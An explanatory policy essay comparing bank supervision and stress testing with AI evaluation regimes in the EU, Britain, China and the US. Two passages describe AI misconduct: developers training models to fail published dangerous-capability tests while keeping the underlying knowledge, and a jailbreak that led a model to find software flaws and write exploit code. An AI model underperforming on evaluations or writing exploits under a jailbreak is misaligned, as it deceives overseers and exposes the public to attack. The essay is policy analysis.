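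The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises banks alongside other agencies. It assigns a dedicated team to each bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed says the team meets the bank's managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and examines the bank. Some examinations cover the same subject at several banks so that officials can compare the banks. The examiners resemble embedded AI evaluators, except that their access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

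If examiners find a weakness, they can privately notify the bank of a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They also give the bank confidential ratings. If the problem is serious, the Fed can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which the bank commits to specific fixes. It can go further and issue formal orders and fines.

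Bank examiners' findings are private partly because a public warning could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Privacy would also be useful for AI, since an examiner could tell a developer about a weakness in its safeguards without telling criminals. But privacy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone has fixed the problem.

A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but it can sometimes change regulators. The Federal Reserve's voting record (2026) shows that its board did not object in April when United Texas Bank moved to another federal supervisor, though one of the seven governors, Michael Barr, dissented. A bank may have good reasons to switch, but a country with several AI regulators would need to stop developers from picking the most lenient one.

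### How a stress test works

The stress test is the closest existing parallel to a regulator-run evaluation of an AI model. The Fed estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The test has four steps:

1. The Fed writes a scenario. In the 2026 version, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).
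2. Each bank sends the Fed detailed data on its loans, investments and trading.
3. The Fed runs the scenario and the data through 21 models of its own, which project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters. It assumes that the bank keeps lending, so a bank can't pass by planning to shrink.
4. The Fed works out how far the bank's capital ratio (its capital as a share of its assets, weighted by risk) would fall. It adds a year of planned dividends, and the total becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer", with a minimum of 2.5%.

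Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 13% and falls to 9.5% at the worst point of the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is the 3.5-point fall plus the dividends, or 4%. Added to the basic minimum of 4.5%, this makes a requirement of 8.5%. If the bank's capital ratio falls below that, the Fed limits what it can pay to shareholders.

The largest banks also have to run the Fed's scenario through their own models. Supervisors can then compare each bank's result with the Fed's independent one and ask about any difference. The penalty is also proportionate, because a worse result means a larger buffer rather than closure. An AI regulator could similarly require tighter security or a slower release as test results got worse, instead of only approving or banning a model.

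### The 2009 test

The first US stress test took place during the financial crisis, when investors didn't know which banks were solvent and assumed the worst. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists reviewed the 19 largest institutions, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). They estimated that a deeper recession would cause about $600 billion of further losses in 2009 and 2010. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, $185 billion in total. Federal Reserve officials calculated that these banks had already covered $110 billion of this, which left $75 billion to raise.

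Supervisors normally keep examination results secret, but this time they published each bank's results. The Federal Reserve explained that greater clarity would do more to reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. Barr (2025), who had worked on the test at the Treasury, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that nine of the ten banks found the money from private sources within six months.

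The test probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause, because the government was also guaranteeing bank funding and had promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it elsewhere. That promise made it safer to publish bad results. An AI regulator that announced a dangerous flaw in a widely used model would have no similar way to protect the public while the developer fixed the flaw.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

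The Fed has long published its stress test scenarios, but until recently it described its models only in outline. In December 2024 banking associations sued, arguing that the Fed should let the public comment on models and scenarios that determine legal requirements. The Fed had already begun to plan changes, and in October 2025 it released the models' equations, variables and coefficients for public comment.

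In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve made a reasonable case for disclosing its models. It argued that outside experts would find mistakes in them, that banks could plan their capital better, and that the public would have more confidence in the test's fairness.

Barr compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But they did not make the banks much safer, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a real recession approached, when they would have become prohibitively expensive.

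Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. The banks had used them while most details of the models were still secret, so secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, though it probably makes gaming harder.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also predicted that public comments would weaken the test over time, because banks would object to any assumption that raises their requirements but not to those that are too generous. If every bank studies the same published models, they may all buy the assets whose risks the models underestimate. Barr calculated that three groups of model changes would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

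*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board approved the final rules in September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against. The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects averaging to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍).

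In the meantime, the test has less effect on banks. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the freeze left the buffers at outdated levels. Large banks' capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any since the 2020 reform, but the result changed no bank's buffer (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). It is too early to know whether disclosure will increase gaming.

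The dispute is hard to settle because banks press hardest to see the test when the result costs them money, which is also when they have the most reason to game it. Barr proposed to stop using the test to set capital requirements. A fixed rule would set a higher requirement to make up the difference, and supervisors could keep changing the test to look for new dangers.

AI regulators would face the same problem. AISI can keep its tasks secret fairly easily because a developer can still sell a model that fails them. If a regulator could block a release, the developer would want to know exactly what the test was and might go to court to find out.

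### The same problem with AI benchmarks

If testers publish a benchmark, a developer can train its model on the questions, either deliberately or by accident because copies end up in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a third of the test. It will score about 60%, which overstates its ability by 20 points.

On tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, the developer wants a low score. It could do the equivalent of a macro hedge by training the model to refuse or fail the published questions without removing the underlying knowledge. A chemistry model might refuse all 600 questions in DualChem and still answer a similar question outside the set.

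An AI regulator could publish the threats it tests for, its scoring rules and a few sample tasks, but keep the real tasks secret and replace them regularly. As Barr said of the Fed's models, details can't be taken back once they are published. Independent experts with security clearance could check that the tasks were fair. Replacing the tasks would take more work than changing the unemployment rate in a bank scenario, since a test like Zero Energy takes months to build.

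### When banks estimate their own risk

The Fed runs its own models in the stress test, but other banking rules let banks use their own. Under the traditional approach, a regulator assigns each type of loan a risk weight, which is used to set capital. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital it must hold. If the requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only €4 million at 50%.

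*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual German loans to see what happened when banks could do this. Banks adopted the new approach in stages, so some loans were under the new rules while others were still under the old. An earlier draft (2015) found that the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if a bank predicted that 1% of its borrowers would default, 1.5% to 2% did.

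Optimism alone doesn't explain this result, because the banks seem to have charged for risk they did not report. Even for the same borrower in the same year, banks reported a lower chance of default on loans under the model-based approach but charged higher interest on them, according to a Cato Institute brief on the research, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. A related paper, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where a low estimate saved no capital. Behn and colleagues also found more under-reporting at banks that gained more from it.

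*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found evidence that banks also under-report the risk of their trading. Banks estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times a year. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its estimates substantially more often in the following quarter. Turbulent markets can also cause large losses, so a single breach proves little, but the link with low capital suggests a motive for under-reporting. The under-reporting was worst when risk to the whole financial system was high, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

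These studies suggest that an AI developer's self-assessment will be least reliable when its model is close to a threshold that would trigger expensive safeguards. A regulator with few staff could start by re-testing the models that narrowly passed, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers, many of them technology companies, rushed to withdraw their money. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review, led by Barr, of its own supervision.

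When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks according to CCUL, a credit union association. This total overstates how perceptive the examiners were, because 13 of the findings concerned computer systems and data, and only one, from November 2022, concerned how the bank modelled interest rate risk. But six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who wanted their money back, and examiners had raised all six in November 2021, 16 months before the failure.

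The team considered downgrading the bank's governance rating that autumn. Officials decided they didn't have enough evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. The Fed's rules presume that officials will take at least informal enforcement action after such a downgrade, and they began to draft a memorandum of understanding. In December the team told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank collapsed.

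*Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) reported Barr's conclusion that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. The Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Barr had some interest in this explanation, since it puts much of the blame on policies that began before he took charge of supervision in 2022. But the delay in drafting the memorandum happened after he did.

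The examiners had access that any AI evaluator would want, and the Fed had the legal authority to act, but they did not make the bank fix its problems in time. An AI law that gave evaluators full access to a company could fail in the same way, because finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

The presumption at Silicon Valley Bank had no deadline. One remedy would be to attach a deadline to every serious finding. If the developer missed it, a restriction would take effect automatically unless a senior official signed a waiver. Delay would then lead to a restriction by default, and the official would be responsible for any exception.

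The Fed was also unprepared for the bank's rapid growth. The bank crossed the $100 billion threshold for closer supervision in 2021, but the Fed didn't build the new supervisory team until afterwards, partly because senior officials worried about applying the stricter standards early. AI laws also use thresholds, such as $500 million of revenue, and a successful start-up could pass one within months. Regulators should be allowed to start learning about a company before it reaches the threshold.

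Supervision can also weaken again once people forget a crisis. By November 2025, the Fed planned to cut 30% of its supervision staff by the end of 2026, according to Reg Report's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025).

### What AI developers lack

Capital protects a bank against losses from almost any cause, so it still helps if a supervisor expects a property crash and gets a trade war instead. AI safety has no equivalent, so a regulator has to be right about which dangers to prepare for. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment, and money set aside for victims can't stop a pandemic.

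Banks also have long records of losses. The Fed can estimate how many mortgages will default at 10% unemployment because it has data from past recessions, and researchers could catch German banks under-reporting risk because borrowers default every year. AI catastrophes have no such record, so a regulator couldn't catch a developer under-reporting the risk in the same way.

Deposit insurance gives the government another reason to supervise banks closely. Because the government has promised to protect depositors up to a limit, it has a direct financial interest in whether a bank is sound. The insurance also gives supervisors a powerful threat, since a bank that lost it would quickly lose its customers. AI developers have no comparable arrangement with the government.

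## What can regulators in the EU, Britain and China do now?

Of the three, only the EU has given a public authority powers over frontier models similar to those a bank supervisor has over banks. Britain has experienced testers but no law that requires developers to let them test their models. China bars companies from launching a chatbot until officials have accepted it, but they mostly check for forbidden content rather than dangerous capabilities.

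| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | AISI | The developer, then internet regulators |
| Trigger | Gaps in the developer's information, or a possible systemic risk | The developer agrees | A plan to offer the public a service that could influence opinion |
| Access | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | Whatever the developer offers | The service, its test results and details of its training data |
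| What may follow | Required safeguards, restriction, recall, fines | Advice and published findings | Refusal, correction or suspension |

### The EU: self-assessment with a right to check

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer must then itself evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

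The Commission, acting mostly through the AI Office, can check the work in several steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints, can evaluate the model if those documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.
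3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request changes, from simple compliance with the Act to a recall.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a request for measures.

A request under Article 93 is backed by a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. The largest single fine under California's SB 53 would equal less than half an hour. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The developer may prefer that to a long dispute about whether its model is dangerous.

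Before the AI Office can evaluate a model, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and have one of the two grounds in Article 92. The second ground is broad. The Act gives a "qualified alert" about a model from a panel of independent scientists as the main example of a reason to investigate, but not the only one, so a well-argued suspicion is probably enough.

The provision for outside experts also avoids a weakness of the Gujarat audits, because the Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the experts. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office can therefore test models without employing a specialist in every danger, though it still needs enough expertise to notice a contractor's poor work.

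### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

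Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for judging risk. The developer must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market. In some cases, the full report can follow up to 15 working days later.

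Officials may therefore first see the results on launch day. The EU doesn't require them to approve the report, or the developer to wait for a reply, before release. If the AI Office disagreed with a developer's conclusion, it would have to begin with Article 91 while the public was already using the model.

The chapter requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are understandable given how few frontier evaluators exist. But the developer normally chooses the evaluator, so it can still look for a lenient one.

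The chapter's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The five-day rule could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The four months since enforcement began are too short to judge how firmly the AI Office will use its powers. The procedure also makes a quick first case unlikely, because officials may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before each of three steps: requesting documents, requesting access and requesting measures. If each dialogue took a month,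 a developer that released a major version every eight weeks would have replaced the model before the third dialogue ended.

That delay might not matter much for a model on the developer's own servers, because its successor will probably share its weaknesses and the AI Office can ask about both. But if the model's weights are published, thousands of people would already have copied it by the time three months of dialogue ended and the Commission ordered a recall.

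### Britain: testing by invitation

AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, but warn that it relies on developers’ goodwill and that its access has been under threat.

Part of the threat came from Washington. At a parliamentary hearing in July 2026, shortly after the US government's interventions in June, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, said that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". The transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), shows that the minister Kanishka Narayan did not dispute this. He replied with a general plan to reduce dependence by securing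 enough of what Britain can't make, buying it from more than one supplier, and building some things at home.

The Trump administration had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give AISI new models before release, then reversed the request, according to the Telegraph. The Straits Times ran a Reuters account of that story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), on 12 October. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters, so the evidence for both the request and the reversal is the Telegraph's reporting alone. That reporting fits with AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November.

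If the report is right, a foreign government could have cut off Britain's main source of knowledge about frontier models without breaking any law or agreement. Narayan's plan works better for chips than for access to frontier models, because Britain can buy chips from several companies, while only a few American developers build the most capable models. AISI could still download and test open models, but these trail the best closed ones, so it would be studying dangers that criminals with access to the closed models had known about for months.

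### Ten gaps in British law

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report praises AISI's work but points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

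AISI's inability to overrule a developer is easy to overlook because, in its best-known test, AISI and OpenAI agreed that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold. If OpenAI had decided that the model fell short of it, AISI could only have published its disagreement.

The committee identified ten gaps:

- Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
- Before release, it has no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no requirement for evidence that a model is safe. It also has too few controls on training, internal use and containment, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
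- Once something has gone wrong, it lacks compulsory incident reporting, powers to restrict or halt a model, adequate liability and redress, and enough protection for whistleblowers.

The EU has at least a partial answer to most of these. The first is harder, because even under the EU's code the developer decides which risks are acceptable. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. This seems right in principle, since the people at risk from a pandemic or a cyberattack have no say in a company's framework. But a minister would then have to specify, with a number or at least a clear description, how much danger the country will tolerate, something governments have so far avoided doing.

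The committee also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It considers none of these sufficient alone. It acknowledges that all the domestic measures face a difficulty because American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also raised related concerns in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), has a chapter on problems with existing protections that covers evaluation and testing by regulators before a system reaches the market. Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was still "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

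### The December dispute

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Lin (2026) reports in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* that Metreweli also wanted developers to help defenders first when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and to keep a human in charge of decisions as AI systems gain autonomy.

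Metreweli gave two main reasons for testing early. The first was the severity of the possible harm. AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons, or help people attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the economy, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). The second was that "released models cannot be recalled", though this applies only to models with published weights.

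Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared the proposed tests to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. AISI's share, about 0.004%, is a poor guide to whether it has enough money, because a test costs far less than the data centres that presumably account for much of the £2 trillion. The main expense of a test like Zero Energy is specialists' time, not computing power.

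The following day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also argued that the race is largely between the United States and China, so no country could pass such a law alone, and that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as players with no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

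The two positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Metreweli asked companies to make independent testing a normal part of development, and Reynolds rejected a statute that would force them to. Someone could agree with both, but would then have to explain what Britain should do about a developer that declines independent testing.

A developer that earned £1 billion a year from British customers would be unlikely to leave Britain to avoid a test that cost it £5 million in staff time. It might refuse the test if it feared that every other country would copy the rule, but the EU already claims a right to test developers' models, and the large American developers still sell there.

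A company would more plausibly delay a launch than leave the market. If British law required a three-week test before release, a company could launch in America three weeks earlier than in Britain. Criminals abroad could then use the model against British hospitals while the hospitals' security staff were still waiting for it. Reynolds similarly argued that Britain needs access to advanced technology to deal with the risks it creates. For cyberattacks, I find this a good argument against a British approval gate.

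It is a much weaker argument against a duty to give AISI access. Parliament could require developers to give AISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards a few weeks before launch, and let them launch whatever the tests found. This would not delay the release for British customers, and AISI would no longer depend on developers choosing to give it access. Byrne has argued that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and this would be one of the least demanding.

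Officials have a different fear, which The Guardian reported and Constantin repeats, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. The reported request from Washington makes this hard to dismiss. A legal duty would give a friendly developer a reason to keep sharing its models if the US government asked it to stop. But it might also force the company to choose between British law and the wishes of a much more powerful government, and the company would probably side with Washington. Voluntary access offers no protection against the same request, so Britain has reason to negotiate with Washington whether or not Parliament legislates.

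The British government plans to seek international agreement first. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has outlined plans for common technical standards, transparency and independent verification, while keeping the option of introducing protections before the talks end. Reynolds's comments suggest that the government is less likely to use that option for testing.

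### China: approval for public chatbots

China, unlike the EU and Britain, requires companies to get approval before they launch some generative AI services. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public in mainland China a generative service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Although the official term is "filing", the company can't launch the service until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts the filing.

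The company tests the model first. A technical standard from 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out what it must do:

- It checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%.
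- It asks questions that the model should refuse, drawn from a bank of at least 500, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It asks questions that the model should answer, drawn from another bank of at least 500, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last test, a limit on needless refusals, is a good idea that other governments could copy. Without it, a developer can pass almost any safety test by making its model refuse everything.

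After its self-assessment, the company applies to the regulator's provincial office, where officials can question the model themselves before the national office reviews the case. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. After launch, regulators can inspect a service, order corrections to it, suspend it, and make the company explain its training data and algorithms.

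The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first group includes calls to overthrow the government and the promotion of terrorism. None of the 31 directly concerns whether a model can help design a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network or escape human control. The 2024 standard did tell developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malicious software and biological and chemical weapons, but set no test or pass mark for them. The September 2025 version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework also discusses loss of control and weapons, but only as guidance.

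The filing rules also leave out the stages where some of the worst dangers arise. They exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Because the rules regulate services, a company that only publishes weights for others to download probably doesn't have to file. This is a large omission for the rest of the world because Chinese developers are among the leading publishers of open weights.

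China's experience is still useful evidence about whether requiring approval before release is practical. Hundreds of services have passed through its system, and Chinese companies have remained competitive, contrary to the prediction that any approval system would halt an AI industry. But checking for forbidden content is much easier than checking for dangerous capabilities. Officials can judge an answer about a banned political topic in seconds, whereas a single run on AISI's hardest range can last for days. The Chinese regulator could add questions about nerve agents to its tests without restructuring the system, but finding out what an AI agent can do with tools, time and no safeguards would take different staff and far more work on each model.

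### The call for mandatory testing

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to the models to assess their risks, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signatories asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

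The demand for testing adds less than it seems to in the EU, because the AI Act already makes developers evaluate their most capable models and the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. "Mandatory testing" also doesn't specify who would run the tests or whether a failed test would stop a release, so leaders with very different plans could sign the demand.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the two countries that build most frontier models have made no commitment. Britain's absence is odd, because Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. Reynolds is probably right that a developer could afford to make Britain wait. But if the whole EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore turned their statement into a common condition of sale, making them wait as well would cost the developer far more.

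## What happened when Washington held models back in 2026?

The United States did not sign the September statement on mandatory testing, although in June its government had restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. With no law on frontier AI, the government used export-control rules to withdraw Anthropic's models three days after their release, when the company knew of no harm from them. It then asked OpenAI to limit an upcoming launch.

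### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how compulsory to make it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary testing framework.

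The benchmark measures how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer then choose those partners together.

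The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. WSGR Data Advisor adds that officials have no deadline for replying and that developers can do little to challenge a designation. The government could have kept the benchmark questions secret and still published the threshold and a deadline. The benchmark also leaves out biology, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

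Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it only stops officials from citing this part of the order as their authority. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

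Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, they were the same model, but Fable, the public version, had stronger safeguards. Mythos went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to immediately cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

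The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

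Accounts of the warning differ. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details and the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have asked the company to withdraw the model without putting their evidence in writing.

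The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government does not appear to have published any tests that contradict it. If the result is correct, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere.

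### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company made several promises as well:

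- It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint testing and research.
- It would work with officials and competitors on a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Most of these concern future models, so the government used the recall of one model to get something close to a testing agreement for later ones.

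According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI tested the old ones. If CAISI already held that view by 12 June, the Commerce Department either overruled its own specialists or didn't ask them.

The case also shows the limits of testing before release. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private evaluators and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Yet within three days of the launch, officials learned of a bypass they considered serious. Either the testers had missed it, or they had seen something similar and thought it unimportant.

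### Allies lose access too

Just Security notes that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

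A week before the recall, the president had signed a memorandum ordering American security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off AI systems they depend on. Washington then made Anthropic cut off systems that friendly governments depended on. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its remaining Mythos partners, including those abroad. This fits Liam Byrne's complaint in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some models.

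The episode probably did more to weaken allies' trust in American AI than to stop foreign hackers. An ally that fears another sudden cut-off has a reason to use an open model it can run itself, even if that model is less capable and has weaker safeguards.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company it needs a licence to export something and takes effect without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

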